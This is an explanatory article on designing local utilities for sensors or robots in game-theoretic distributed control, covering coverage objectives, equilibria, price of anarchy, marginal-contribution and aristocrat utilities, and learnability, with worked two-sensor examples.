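# Designing local utilities so that independent sensors maximise shared coverage

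## The coverage problem and the game built from it

Local utility design is a method for controlling a group of sensors or robots in which each one picks its own position or target. The designer chooses the quantity that each sensor tries to maximise, called its local utility, aiming for the separate choices to add up to good coverage of a shared area. The method belongs to game-theoretic control, a branch of control engineering that uses game theory's notions of equilibrium and learning. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, traces it to work from 2007, including an article by Arslan, Marden and Shamma on assigning vehicles to targets. These engineers used a game as the plan for a control system, whereas game theory had until then mostly described how existing decision makers interact. The literature also calls a sensor an agent, player, node or vehicle, and calls a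 cell, meaning any place or object worth watching, a resource, sector, target or task.

### The task, and why a central planner often cannot do it

A sensor has a limited range and often a limited field of view, so it has to choose what to watch. Zhu and Martinez (2010), in *Distributed coverage games for mobile visual sensor networks*, consider cameras that move over a grid of squares. Each camera sees a slice of a ring, bounded by a nearest distance, a farthest distance and an angle of view. It can turn and zoom freely but can move only to a neighbouring square at each step, and it learns what a square is worth only by looking at it. *Cooperative Control and Potential Games* (2009) also treats sensor coverage with similarly restricted moves. In other versions, the sensors stay in place and choose an orientation. Bhargav, Xu and colleagues (2026) study one such version in *Distributed Equilibrium-Seeking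 in Target Coverage Games via Self-Configurable Networks under Limited Communication*, where an attacker also keeps moving the targets.

A central planner collects all the information, works out the best arrangement and sends each sensor its orders. Guitouni and Becker (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Coverage for Robot Swarms*, give two cases where this approach breaks down. In the first, 200 drones watch a wildfire with 500 hotspots. The exact central method they consider lists every disc-shaped region that a drone might usefully cover, and 500 hotspots produce about 125 million of them. In the second, drones inspect a bridge 1.2 km long, where Wi-Fi reaches about 100 m and the metal structure shortens that range further, so no planner can stay in touch with the whole swarm.

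Guitouni and Becker also compared their distributed procedure with a central solver. In their tests, every asset needed one, two or three robots watching it, and the aim was to achieve this with the smallest total sensing area. The central solver took up to 2,053 seconds, while the distributed procedure took less than 5. But the total sensing area of the distributed layouts had an average gap to the optimum of about 46% on one set of problems and 69% on the other. When 70 new assets appeared in the middle of a mission, the central solver needed 82 seconds to work out a new plan. Guitouni and Becker conclude that central optimisation is still preferable for planning in advance, when time and communication allow it. The gaps show that going without a central planner can require much more sensing area, but they don't measure what utility design can achieve, because the procedure is a hand-built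 set of bidding and swapping rules rather than a game with designed utilities.

Even a planner with perfect information would face a hard computation. Ten sensors with four orientations each have 4^10 joint choices, a little over a million, and each additional sensor multiplies that number by four. Some problems with enormous numbers of choices have shortcuts, but this one is NP-hard in general. A method that always found the best joint choice in time polynomial in the size of the problem would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Zhu and Martinez note that a version with static sensors is equivalent to the weapon-target assignment problem, a known hard problem from military planning.

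Efficient approximation also has a limit. Paccagnan cites a 1998 theorem by Uriel Feige about the simplest coverage problem, which is to pick a fixed number of sets from a list so that they cover as many elements as possible. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best coverage. The greedy algorithm, which adds whichever set helps most at each step, achieves this fraction when all the sets come from a single list. When each sensor has its own list of options, the greedy guarantee drops to one half. It is fairer to judge a distributed method against these figures than against 100%. They are worst cases, and a particular problem may be much easier.

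### What "self-interested" means

Papers in this field describe sensors as selfish or self-interested. In most of them, this means only that each sensor is programmed to compare its options by its own local utility, without directly considering the group. Paccagnan insists that the agents are "purely programmable machines" and that game theory serves as a set of tools, not as a description of egoists. Gopalakrishnan (2010), in *An Architectural View of Game Theoretic Control*, notes that engineers design the decision makers, whereas economists take them as given.

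Marden and Wierman (2008), in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage*, distinguish planners who lack the authority to assign anyone, as in a transport system full of independent drivers, from planners who have that authority but prefer not to use it. They put sensor coverage in the second group, because autonomous sensors cope better with failures and need less communication. If the sensors were separately owned, a designer could change their behaviour only through something their owners value, such as payments, which someone would have to fund. The designer of programmed sensors has more freedom, because each sensor's utility is just a number in software. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, argue on these grounds that budget balance, the requirement that the local utilities add up exactly to the group's total,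 makes sense when people share real costs but has little bearing on engineered systems.

### Cells, values and the coverage objective

The standard model is small. There are n sensors and a finite set of cells, and each cell r has a value v_r of zero or more. Each sensor i has a list of allowed actions, and an action is a set of cells that the sensor can watch at once. The list can encode almost any physical limit: a camera on a north wall simply has no action that includes the southern cells. Once every sensor has chosen, let j_r be the number of sensors watching cell r. The coverage objective is

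W = Σ v_r · w(j_r), summed over all cells r,

where w(j) is the multiple of a cell's value that j sensors obtain from it, and w(0) = 0. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, use the same formula for facility location, target assignment and network interdiction as well as for sensors. Two choices of w account for most of the work on coverage.

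In simple coverage, w(j) = 1 for every j ≥ 1. A cell counts in full once a sensor watches it, and further sensors add nothing, so W is the total value of the watched cells.

For detection, each sensor has probability p of noticing an event in a cell it watches, and w(j) = 1 − (1 − p)^j is the probability that at least one of j sensors notices it. With p = 0.5, one sensor obtains 0.5 of the cell's value, two obtain 0.75 and three obtain 0.875. Setting p = 1 gives simple coverage again. Marden and Wierman use submarine tracking as an example. The value of a sector is the prior probability that the submarine is there, so W is the probability that the sensors find it. They also let each sensor i have its own detection probability p_i, replacing (1 − p)^j with the product of the terms (1 − p_i).

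The model makes some strong assumptions. It adds up value over cells, so it cannot represent two cells that are worth watching only together. In the version with w(j), only the number of sensors on a cell matters, so a good camera counts the same as a poor one. The detection formula also assumes that sensors miss events independently. Two cameras in the same fog bank tend to miss the same events, so the formula overestimates their combined chance of detection.

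### A two-sensor example

The smallest interesting case under simple coverage has two sensors and three cells, X, Y and Z, with values 10, 9 and 1. Sensor 1 can watch X or Y, and sensor 2 can watch X or Z. There are four joint choices, written with sensor 1's cell first.

| Joint choice | Cells covered | W |
|---|---|---|
| (Y, X) | X and Y | 19 |
| (X, Z) | X and Z | 11 |
| (X, X) | X | 10 |
| (Y, Z) | Y and Z | 10 |

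The best arrangement sends sensor 1 to its second-best cell, because sensor 2 has no other good option. The greedy algorithm can miss this arrangement. It covers X first, and either sensor can do that. If sensor 2 takes X, sensor 1 takes Y and W is 19, but if sensor 1 takes X, only Z remains for sensor 2 and W is 11.

### Diminishing returns

Both forms of w are submodular, a property that most of the theory relies on. A function of a set is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding an item to a small set helps at least as much as adding the same item to a larger set that contains the small one. In symbols, f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T) whenever S is a subset of T and x is not in T. In the example, sensor 2 on X adds 10 when no other sensor is in place, but 10 − 10 = 0 when sensor 1 is already there.

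Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) prove the general statement for simple coverage in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*. If x newly covers a cell when added to the larger set T, it would also newly cover that cell when added to S, so the gain over T cannot exceed the gain over S. For the whole cell model, Paccagnan gives a test that needs only w. If w never falls and its successive steps never grow, W is submodular. The steps for simple coverage are 1, 0, 0 and so on. For detection, the j-th step is p(1 − p)^(j−1), so on a cell worth 10 with p = 0.5, the first three sensors add 5, 2.5 and 1.25.

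Some sensing tasks fail the test of diminishing returns. If one bearing barely narrows down a target's position but two bearings determine it, the second sensor adds more than the first, so the increments of w grow. Such objectives are supermodular, and results about coverage do not automatically apply to them. Marden and Wierman warn that without some assumption about W, sensors choosing separately can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible value.

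### Equilibrium, and how to grade it

To turn the coverage problem into a game, the designer gives each sensor i a local utility U_i, which may depend on every sensor's action. A pure Nash equilibrium (hereafter "equilibrium") is a joint choice of actions in which no sensor can raise its own utility by changing only its own action. Sensors that revise their actions one at a time to raise their own utilities stop changing them if they reach an equilibrium.

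The most obvious utility for each sensor is the value of the cell it watches, regardless of what the others do. Singh and Brown call this the communication-denied utility, and its advantage is that a sensor can compute it with no knowledge of the others. Sensor 1 chooses X, worth 10, over Y, worth 9, and sensor 2 chooses X over Z, worth 1. The joint choice (X, X) is the only equilibrium, and W there is 10 out of a possible 19. If sensor 1 moved to Y, W would rise by 9, but its own utility would fall by 1.

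Two ratios measure how well a choice of utilities performs. The price of anarchy is W at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible W, and the price of stability is W at the best equilibrium divided by the best possible W. Neither can exceed 1, and higher is better, although the name "price" suggests the reverse. The utility just described produces a single equilibrium, so both ratios are 10/19, about 0.53.

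The price of stability and the price of anarchy can differ when there are several equilibria. Suppose that each sensor maximises W itself. Then (Y, X) is an equilibrium, since 19 is the highest possible value of W. But (X, Z), with W = 11, is also an equilibrium, because W drops to 10 if sensor 1 alone moves to Y or if sensor 2 alone moves to X. Both sensors would have to switch at the same time to reach 19. The price of stability is now 19/19 = 1 and the price of anarchy is 11/19, about 0.58. So even sensors that maximise the designer's own objective can remain at a poor equilibrium, because an equilibrium rules out only improvements that one sensor can make alone. Marden and Wierman also note that using W directly would require every sensor to know what all the others are doing. One standard remedy is to set each sensor's utility to its marginal contribution, which is W with the sensor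 minus W without it.

A designer usually has to fix the utilities before knowing the terrain, the cell values or even the exact number of sensors. Paccagnan and colleagues therefore define the price of anarchy over a whole family of games, as the lowest ratio that any game in the family produces. A single example gives only an upper bound on it. The two-sensor case, for instance, makes the communication-denied utility look mediocre, but it does much worse with more sensors. If ten sensors each choose between a common cell worth 10 and their own private cell worth 9, all ten go to the common cell and W is 10. The best arrangement sends one sensor to the common cell and the other nine to their private cells, which makes W 10 + 9 × 9 = 91. The ratio is 0.11, and it keeps falling as the group grows.

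Stating such a guarantee about equilibria makes it apply to any procedure that ends in one. It depends on an equilibrium existing. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but a stable sensor layout requires an equilibrium in fixed choices, which some finite games do not have.

### Two separate decisions

A utility measures how good an action is for a sensor. The learning rule, the procedure sensors use to revise their choices over time, determines how a sensor finds a good action, how often it reconsiders, and what it does when two options tie. In *Potential Games Design Using Local Information*, Li, He and colleagues (2018) name utility design and learning rule design as the two basic tasks of game-theoretic control, and count being able to handle them separately as an advantage of the approach.

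Utilities and learning rules cannot always be designed separately. Gopalakrishnan observes that some rules behave badly with some utilities, and that in most earlier applications the two had been designed together for one particular task. The proposed solution is to make both conform to a class of games, much as the Internet Protocol lets any application run over any physical network because both conform to one narrow standard. The usual choice is potential games, in which, when a sensor changes its choice, one common function changes by exactly the same amount as that sensor's utility. Every potential game with finitely many joint choices has an equilibrium, and many known learning rules reach one. A designer who stays within the class can therefore combine any suitable utility with any suitable rule.

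The two-sensor example shows how the choice of utility and the choice of learning rule each affect coverage. With the communication-denied utility, every learning rule that settles at an equilibrium yields 10, because (X, X) is the only equilibrium. With W as the utility, the learning rule determines whether the sensors finish at 19 or 11.

### Prescribing the movement instead

Engineers can also skip the game and write down directly how each robot should move. *Coverage control for mobile sensing networks* (Cortés, Martínez and colleagues, 2002) gives the best-known method. Its vehicles move over a continuous area in which a density marks how important each point is, and sensing gets worse with distance. The method minimises the squared distance from each point to its assigned vehicle, weighted by the density and added up over the area. For any given positions, this total is smallest when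 each point is assigned to the nearest vehicle, which splits the area into regions known as Voronoi cells. The gradient of the total with respect to vehicle i's position p_i is then 2M_i(p_i − C_i), where M_i is the total importance of its region and C_i is the region's centre of mass. Each vehicle therefore heads for the centre of mass of its own region, at a speed proportional to the distance, and the regions keep changing as the vehicles move.

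A vehicle needs only the positions of its neighbours to do this. Cortés and colleagues prove that the cost never rises and that the vehicles approach an arrangement in which each sits at the centre of its own region. They add that this arrangement may not be the best one. If the area has two centres of importance, the group can settle with too many vehicles at one and too few at the other, which is the same kind of trap as (X, Z).

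This law of motion is specific to a cost function that counts only the nearest vehicle to each point. A second sensor covering the same point therefore adds no value, whereas it does under the detection objective. The method also requires a smooth cost function that a vehicle can reduce by moving in small steps. Sensor 1 in the example cannot do this because it has no position between X and Y.

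## Paying each sensor its marginal contribution

When each sensor's utility is the full value of the cell it watches, both sensors in the example end up on X, because neither loses anything by duplicating the other's work. The marginal contribution credits a sensor only with the coverage that would vanish if that sensor were absent. To calculate it, take W for the current joint choice, remove the sensor while leaving the others where they are, work out W again, and subtract the second figure from the first:

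U_i(a) = W(a_i, a_−i) − W(∅, a_−i)

Here a_i is sensor i's action, a_−i stands for the actions of all the other sensors, and ∅ means that sensor i watches nothing.

At (Y, X), for example, W is 19. Without sensor 1, only X has a sensor and W is 10, so sensor 1 contributes 9. Without sensor 2, only Y has one and W is 9, so sensor 2 contributes 10. The same calculation for all four joint choices gives this table.

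| Joint choice | W | W without sensor 1 | Sensor 1's contribution | W without sensor 2 | Sensor 2's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Y, X) | 19 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| (X, Z) | 11 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| (X, X) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| (Y, Z) | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Two of the four layouts, (Y, X) and (X, Z), are equilibria. At (Y, X), sensor 1's utility would drop from 9 to 0 if it joined sensor 2 on X, and sensor 2's would drop from 10 to 1 if it switched to Z. At (X, Z), sensor 1's utility would drop from 10 to 9 if it switched to Y, and sensor 2's would drop from 1 to 0 if it joined sensor 1 on X. At (X, X), either sensor gains by leaving, and at (Y, Z), either gains by moving to X. The layout that used to be the only equilibrium no longer is one, and sensors that revise their choices one at a time now finish with a total of 19 or 11 instead of 10.

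The contributions need not add up to W. At (X, X), the sensors cover a cell worth 10, but both contributions are zero because either sensor could leave without reducing coverage. Marden and Wierman list this failure of budget balance as a limitation of the design, and note that the total can also exceed W. The total never exceeds W when returns are diminishing, because each sensor's contribution is smallest when all the others are in place.

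### Where the idea comes from, and what alignment means

Gopalakrishnan credits the design to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center, who wanted reward functions for large groups of learning programs. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer call it the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man what his town would have been like if he had never been born.

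The property they were after is alignment, which they call factoredness. A local utility is aligned if, with the other sensors' actions held fixed, a change of sensor i's own action raises U_i exactly when it raises W. In symbols, for every a_−i and every pair of actions a_i and a_i′,

sign[U_i(a_i′, a_−i) − U_i(a_i, a_−i)] = sign[W(a_i′, a_−i) − W(a_i, a_−i)].

A utility equal to the full value of the watched cell fails this condition, because sensor 1's utility falls when it leaves X to sensor 2 and moves to Y, even though W rises.

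Wolpert and Tumer use road traffic to show that it is not enough for W to rise whenever every sensor's utility rises. If W is the sum of the drivers' utilities, anything that helps every driver raises W, yet drivers who each pursue their own fastest trip still cause traffic jams. No driver can make a change on everyone's behalf, so the useful condition concerns one decision maker at a time.

When utilities are aligned with W, a move that raises one sensor's utility also raises W, but it can lower another sensor's utility. With the detection objective and p = 0.5, suppose sensor B is alone on a cell worth 10 and contributes 5, while sensor A is alone on a cell worth 4 and contributes 2. If A joins B, A's contribution rises to 2.5 and W rises from 7 to 7.5, but B's contribution falls from 5 to 2.5. Separate owners might dispute B's loss, but it does no harm for programmed sensors.

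Wolpert and Tumer also describe every aligned utility. U_i is aligned exactly when it depends only on W and the other sensors' actions, and increases with W. This is because alignment requires that, once the others' actions are fixed, two actions that produce the same W have the same utility, and an action that produces a higher W has a higher utility.

### Difference utilities and the proof

The most useful aligned utilities subtract something from W:

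U_i(a) = W(a) − D_i(a_−i)

D_i can be any function that does not depend on sensor i's own action. A utility of this form is called a difference utility, and the marginal contribution is the case D_i = W(∅, a_−i). Any other fixed action can replace ∅ as the comparison action, and this choice mainly affects how quickly sensors learn.

Every difference utility produces a potential game whose potential is W. Suppose that sensor i alone switches from a_i to a_i′. Then

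U_i(a_i′, a_−i) − U_i(a_i, a_−i) = [W(a_i′, a_−i) − D_i(a_−i)] − [W(a_i, a_−i) − D_i(a_−i)]
= W(a_i′, a_−i) − W(a_i, a_−i).

The subtracted term is the same before and after the move, so it cancels. The sensor's utility therefore changes by exactly as much as W, which makes W a potential by definition. Conversely, if W is a potential, U_i − W cannot change when only sensor i moves, so U_i must be W minus a function of the other sensors' actions. Alignment is slightly weaker, because it requires only that the utility and W change in the same direction. If each sensor's utility were the cube of W, it would be aligned but would not change by the same amount as W.

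The proof does not depend on cells. *A Potential Game Approach for Information-Maximizing Cooperative Planning of Sensor Networks* (2014) applies the same idea to sensors that choose where to take measurements. W is now the mutual information between the measurements and the quantities of interest, which is how much the measurements reduce uncertainty about those quantities. Each sensor's utility is the information its measurements add once all the others are known. The chain rule of information splits the total into what the others provide and what sensor i adds, so this utility is again W minus a term that sensor i cannot affect. The paper also identifies a family of utilities with the same potential.

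### Why the best layout is an equilibrium, and why others can be

At the joint choice with the highest W, no sensor can raise W by moving. When a sensor moves, its utility changes by the same amount as W, so no sensor can raise its own utility either. The best joint choice is therefore always an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1. Sensors that move one at a time, and only when they gain, must eventually stop, because every move raises W and there are only finitely many joint choices.

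The sensors may still stop too early, at a layout such as (X, Z) that improves only if both switch at the same time. If W has diminishing returns, even the worst equilibrium achieves at least half of the maximum W, but this guarantee has to be proved separately.

Telling sensors what each cell is worth can make this problem worse. *The Cost of Informing Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2023) studies sensors that use their marginal contribution as their utility but are uncertain about the cells' values. Revealing those values never lowers coverage at the best equilibrium, but it can halve coverage at the worst one.

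Limits on movement add more stopping points. Because their cameras move one square at a time, Zhu and Martinez use a constrained equilibrium, in which no camera can gain from a move it is allowed to make at that moment. Every ordinary equilibrium meets this condition, but so do some other layouts. For example, suppose a single robot is in a corridor of three squares worth 5, 0 and 9, and can watch only one square at a time. If it starts on the first square, it stays there, because its only available move is to the square worth 0.

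Using W itself as every sensor's utility is the case D_i = 0. Each sensor ranks its own actions the same way as with the marginal contribution, so the equilibria are also the same. This is why (Y, X) and (X, Z) were also the equilibria when both sensors maximised W. Giving each of n sensors W/n, an option that Marden and Wierman consider, only changes the scale. With the subtraction, a sensor needs less information to calculate its utility. Sensor 1 can calculate its marginal contribution from the values of X and Y and whether sensor 2 is on X, whereas calculating W also requires the value of Z, a cell that sensor 1 can never watch.

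### When a choice has later effects

The proof assumes that the other sensors' actions stay fixed when one sensor changes its own. In a system that runs for some time, the others may react to the change. Wolpert and Tumer handle this by defining W over the system's entire history. The effect set of a sensor's choice is every part of that history that would change if the choice changed, including the later states of other sensors. To compute the general version of the utility, they clamp the effect set, meaning they replace everything in it with a fixed value (zero in their paper), and subtract the W of this altered history from the W of the actual history.

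A small change to the running example shows why sensor 1's utility must account for sensor 2's reaction. Suppose sensor 1 chooses first, sensor 2 then takes X if it is free and Z otherwise, and W counts only the final layout. If sensor 1 chooses Y, the result is (Y, X) with W = 19. If it chooses X, the result is (X, Z) with W = 11. Removing only sensor 1 from the final layout leaves sensor 2's coverage, worth 10 if sensor 1 chose Y and 1 if it chose X. Sensor 1's utility is then 19 − 10 = 9 for Y and 11 − 1 = 10 for X, so it chooses X, and W is 8 lower than it would have been with Y. Sensor 2's position depends on sensor 1's choice, so sensor 2 belongs to the effect set and should be clamped too. Clamping both sensors gives sensor 1 a utility of 19 − 0 = 19 for Y and 11 − 0 = 11 for X, so it chooses Y.

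The altered history does not have to be physically possible. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call this a crucial strength of the method. A designer who knows W, the actual history and the effect set can calculate the utility without working out how the system would have evolved in the sensor's absence.

The hard part is now identifying the effect set. Any set that contains the true effect set keeps the utility aligned, so including too much is safe in that respect. But clamping the whole system makes the utility W minus a constant, as in the example, and the saving in information is lost. Including too little leaves the utility only approximately aligned, which can be good enough in at least some systems. Wolpert and Tumer describe packet-routing simulations in which routers with guessed effect sets and imperfect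 knowledge of the network still achieved significantly higher total throughput than routers that always knew the shortest paths.

### Why the calculation is local

Removing sensor i lowers the number of sensors by one on each cell it watches and changes nothing elsewhere. The terms for all other cells appear in both W(a) and W(∅, a_−i), so they cancel, leaving

U_i(a) = Σ v_r · [w(j_r) − w(j_r − 1)], summed over the cells r that sensor i watches.

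The bracket is the marginal contribution written as a utility rule, which sets the share of a cell's value that each sensor on it receives. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) still uses this rule as a benchmark. Under simple coverage, the bracket is 1 for a sensor that is alone on a cell and 0 otherwise, so a sensor's utility is the total value of the cells that only it watches. For detection, the bracket is p(1 − p)^(j−1), the probability that one particular sensor notices the event and the other j − 1 miss it.

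The rule adapts to cameras that produce images of different quality. *Cooperative Environmental Monitoring for PTZ Visual Sensor Networks* (Hatanaka, Wasa and Fujita, 2013) studies fixed cameras that pan, tilt and zoom over an environment divided into polygons. In one version of the objective, each polygon is worth the score of its best image. If the best image scores 7 and the second best scores 5, the first camera's marginal contribution is 2 and the second's is 0. A camera needs only the scores for the polygons in its view to calculate its contribution.

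The same saving occurs in problems without sensors. Wolpert and colleagues describe one where 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar, which is unrewarding when nearly empty or overcrowded. To calculate the total reward, an agent needs to know the attendance on all seven nights, but to calculate its marginal contribution it only needs to know the attendance on its own night.

### How far sensors must communicate

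A sensor needs information about another sensor only if both can cover the same cell. If each sensor covers a disc of radius r, any point in two discs is at most r from each centre, so the centres are at most 2r apart. A communication range of 2r therefore reaches every sensor whose information is needed for the current layout. If the radii differ, the required range is the sum of the two. Zhu and Martinez accordingly set the communication range of their cameras to twice the longest sensing range of any camera. Their cameras use a different utility, but it is local in the same way.

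This distance is enough for a sensor to evaluate its current position. The cameras of Zhu and Martinez need no more, because they learn a position's value only after moving there. A sensor that compares positions before moving needs a longer range. If it considers positions up to a distance m away while the others stay still, it could overlap at a new position with a sensor as far as 2r + m from its current position. If the other sensor may also move up to m before its next report, the distance is 2r + 2m. With r = 50 m and m = 10 m, the three ranges are 100 m, 110 m and 120 m.

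*Priority Based Synchronization for Faster Learning in Games* (2022) applies the same reasoning to mobile agents on a graph. The agents move along edges, one node at a time, and each covers its own node and the adjacent ones. Each agent's utility is the total value of the nodes that it alone covers. Two agents' coverage can overlap only if they are within two edges of each other, so an agent considering a move to an adjacent node has to know about others up to three edges away.

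Hatanaka and colleagues require a link between two cameras if any pair of their possible actions would let both see the same polygon, even if their current views are far apart. Since the cameras stay in place, the designer can work out these links once, before the system starts. This rule creates more links than any single set of views needs. In a crowded network where every camera's view could overlap with every other's, each camera is linked to all the others, so locality brings no savings.

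Two thermometers a kilometre apart can provide much of the same information, so geometric overlap is not the right test of redundancy when sensors measure correlated quantities. *Efficient sensor network planning method using approximate potential game* (2017) calculates each sensor's utility from a limited set of neighbours, chosen because their measurements are correlated with those the sensor might take. Omitting the other sensors introduces an error. If this error is zero, the approximate game has exactly the same equilibria as the original game, but this is not guaranteed otherwise.

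### Errors that break alignment

A designer can check a difference utility in simulation by moving one sensor, holding the rest still, and comparing the change in that sensor's utility with the change in W. The two changes must be equal, and if they differ, the size of the gap helps locate the mistake.

If the gap equals the change in the subtracted term, that term depends on the sensor's own action. The sequential example above has this fault when only sensor 1 is removed. Comparing each new position with the sensor's previous one causes the same fault. If sensor 2 stays on X while sensor 1 moves from X to Y and remains there for a second round, sensor 1's utility is 19 − 10 = 9 in the first round and 19 − 19 = 0 in the second, although the layout is the same in both. A sensor that learns from remembered results would have two conflicting records of the same choice.

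If sensor i's utility is its marginal contribution minus a private energy cost c_i(a_i), while W counts only coverage, then a change of action affects its utility and W differently, and the gap equals the change in that cost. The game still has a potential, W − Σ c_i, so the sensors settle down as reliably as before. This makes it easy to miss that they are climbing a function other than W. If sensor 1 has an energy cost equivalent to 10 for watching Y, its utility there is 9 − 10 = −1, so it stays on X. Sensor 2 then goes to Z, and (X, Z) becomes the only equilibrium. This is a worse result for a designer who wants only coverage. After subtracting energy, however, (Y, X) is worth 19 − 10 = 9 and (X, Z) is worth 11, so (X, Z) is better for a designer who also cares about energy, and that designer should include the cost in W.

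Published designs handle energy differently. In *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018), each sensor chooses a sensing radius, where zero means off. Its marginal contribution is the number of grid points that it alone covers minus its energy cost. The whole cost is included because the sensor's choice is compared with being off, which uses no energy. Zhu and Martinez subtract a processing cost equal to the area a camera views, and one of their two learning rules targets a separate measure of network performance instead of the potential. *Payoff-based Inhomogeneous Partially Irrational Play for Potential Game Theoretic Cooperative Control* (2011) adapts their coverage problem but leaves out the energy term and uses the potential as the group's objective.

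Out-of-date information is harder to detect, because the utility passes the test whenever the data are current. The fault appears during operation, when a sensor's actual utility after a move differs from the one it calculated beforehand. If sensor 2 has moved from Z to X but sensor 1 still has the old report, sensor 1 calculates a utility of 10 for X and 9 for Y. It chooses X, where its actual contribution is 0, so W is 10 instead of the 19 it would have been if sensor 1 had chosen Y.

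Simultaneous moves have the same effect, because each sensor responds to positions that the others are leaving. If both sensors start on X and switch to their best options at the same moment, sensor 1 goes to Y and sensor 2 goes to Z. In the next round, each calculates that X is uncovered and worth 10, so both return to it. The pair then alternates between (X, X) and (Y, Z) indefinitely, and W stays at 10 even though both utilities are perfectly aligned with it. The proof assumes that only one sensor moves at a time, so sensors that could overlap must take turns or use a learning rule that tolerates simultaneous moves. Sensors that can never watch the same cell can safely move at the same time, because their effects on W add up.

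## Choosing the comparison action when sensors learn by trial

While the other sensors stay still, W, the marginal contribution and every other difference utility rank a sensor's actions in the same order. A sensor that can calculate its utility for each action therefore makes the same choice under any of them. Many sensors can't do this calculation because they have no model of the area or of what they will detect there. Instead, they try actions and remember the payoffs. The other sensors are changing their actions too, so part of any change in a sensor's payoff comes from what the others did. The comparison action affects how large that part is.

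### Learnability as a signal-to-noise ratio

Suppose one of 100 sensors can raise W by 1 by switching to a better action. The other 99 are also trying out different actions, and each adds an independent variance of 1 to W. If the sensor's utility is W, the noise has a standard deviation of √99, or about 10, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.1. Now suppose only four of the other sensors can ever cover the same cells as this one. If the sensor's utility is its marginal contribution, the effects of the remaining 95 cancel, the standard deviation falls to √4 = 2, and the ratio rises to 0.5.

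This difference greatly affects learning time. If a sensor tries each of two actions m times and compares the average payoffs, the standard error of the comparison is the noise multiplied by √(2/m). For the true difference to be twice the standard error, the sensor needs about 800 trials of each action at a ratio of 0.1, but only 32 at a ratio of 0.5. During 800 trials, the other sensors may have changed which actions they choose, which makes the early payoffs misleading.

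Tumer and Wolpert (2003), in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call this ratio learnability. For two actions b and c of sensor i, it is

Λ = |E[U_i | b] − E[U_i | c]| / √( Σ f(d) · Var[U_i | d] ), summed over the sensor's own actions d,

where f(d) is the weight given to action d and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest case, the averages and variances are taken over what the other sensors might do. The full definition takes them over the set of past payoffs that the sensor learns from. Tumer and Wolpert state that if one utility has higher learnability than another for every pair of actions, then, suitably scaled, it leads the sensor on average to actions that rank higher among its options.

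A utility needs to be aligned with W as well as highly learnable. The communication-denied utility, which is the full value of the watched cell, contains no noise from other sensors, but it isn't aligned with W. An aligned utility generally has to contain some of this noise, because a sensor's best action depends on what the others are doing.

### Absence, a fixed action or an average

The term D_i subtracted in a difference utility can depend only on the other sensors' actions, but within that limit the designer can choose whichever D_i maximises learnability.

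Assume that the others choose independently of sensor i's current action. D_i then shifts the average payoff of every action by the same amount, so the numerator of Λ is the same for all difference utilities. That leaves the denominator, which is smallest when D_i follows W(d, a_−i) as closely as possible across all the sensor's own actions d. For any given a_−i, the single number closest to a set of values, in weighted mean square, is their weighted mean. The best choice, up to a constant, is therefore the expected value of W over the sensor's own possible actions:

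AU_i(a) = W(a) − Σ f(d) · W(d, a_−i), summed over the sensor's own actions d.

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, call this the aristocrat utility because it measures an action against the sensor's average action. They derive it for more general learners, using some approximations.

In the two-sensor example, suppose sensor 2 picks X or Z with equal probability while sensor 1 learns about X and Y, and sensor 1's two actions have equal weight. The aristocrat utility then subtracts (10 + 19)/2 = 14.5 when sensor 2 is on X and (11 + 10)/2 = 10.5 when it is on Z.

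| Sensor 1's utility | Payoffs for X (sensor 2 on X, on Z) | Payoffs for Y (sensor 2 on X, on Z) | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W itself | 10, 11 | 19, 10 | 1.25 |
| Compared with absence | 0, 10 | 9, 9 | 1.13 |
| Compared with always watching Y | −9, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.13 |
| Aristocrat utility | −4.5, 0.5 | 4.5, −0.5 | 1.60 |

In every row, Y yields 4 more than X on average, and only the noise differs. With two sensors, W is slightly more learnable than the marginal contribution, since there is hardly any outside noise to remove. If 98 distant sensors each add a variance of 1 to W, W's learnability falls to 0.38 and the other three figures stay the same. Any comparison action removes noise from sensors that never overlap with this one. Using the average as the comparison is better than using absence only for reducing noise from sensors that do overlap.

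### What the average costs

A sensor needs one extra value of W to compare an action with absence. Computing the aristocrat utility requires a value for every action the sensor could have taken, as well as more information about the other sensors. When sensor 1 is on Y, its marginal contribution is 9 wherever sensor 2 is, so it needs no message from sensor 2. Its aristocrat utility is 4.5 if sensor 2 is on X and −0.5 otherwise, so it has to know whether sensor 2 is there.

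Ideally, the weights f are the probabilities with which the sensor picks its actions. Those probabilities change once the sensor starts learning from the new utility, which is then no longer the aristocrat utility for the sensor's current behaviour. Wolpert and Tumer call this the self-consistency problem. A designer can avoid it by fixing the weights, for example at equal values. The utility then has slightly more noise than necessary but stays exactly aligned.

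An approximation that takes less computation subtracts W at the average action instead of the average of W. The average action puts a fraction of the sensor in each place, such as half on X and half on Y. The two terms are equal only when W is linear between the real actions. Under the detection objective with p = 0.5, half a sensor on an otherwise empty cell detects an event with probability 1 − 0.5^0.5 = 0.29, whereas a sensor that is there half the time detects it with probability 0.25. The utility remains aligned under this approximation because the average action is also a fixed comparison action.

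The full average is impractical when agents learn sequences of actions. In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert had robots collect tokens on a grid, with four possible moves at each of ten steps. The full average for each robot would cover 4^10 sequences, more than a million. The researchers instead averaged over only the latest move, and the resulting utility did no better than one based on comparison with the robot's absence.

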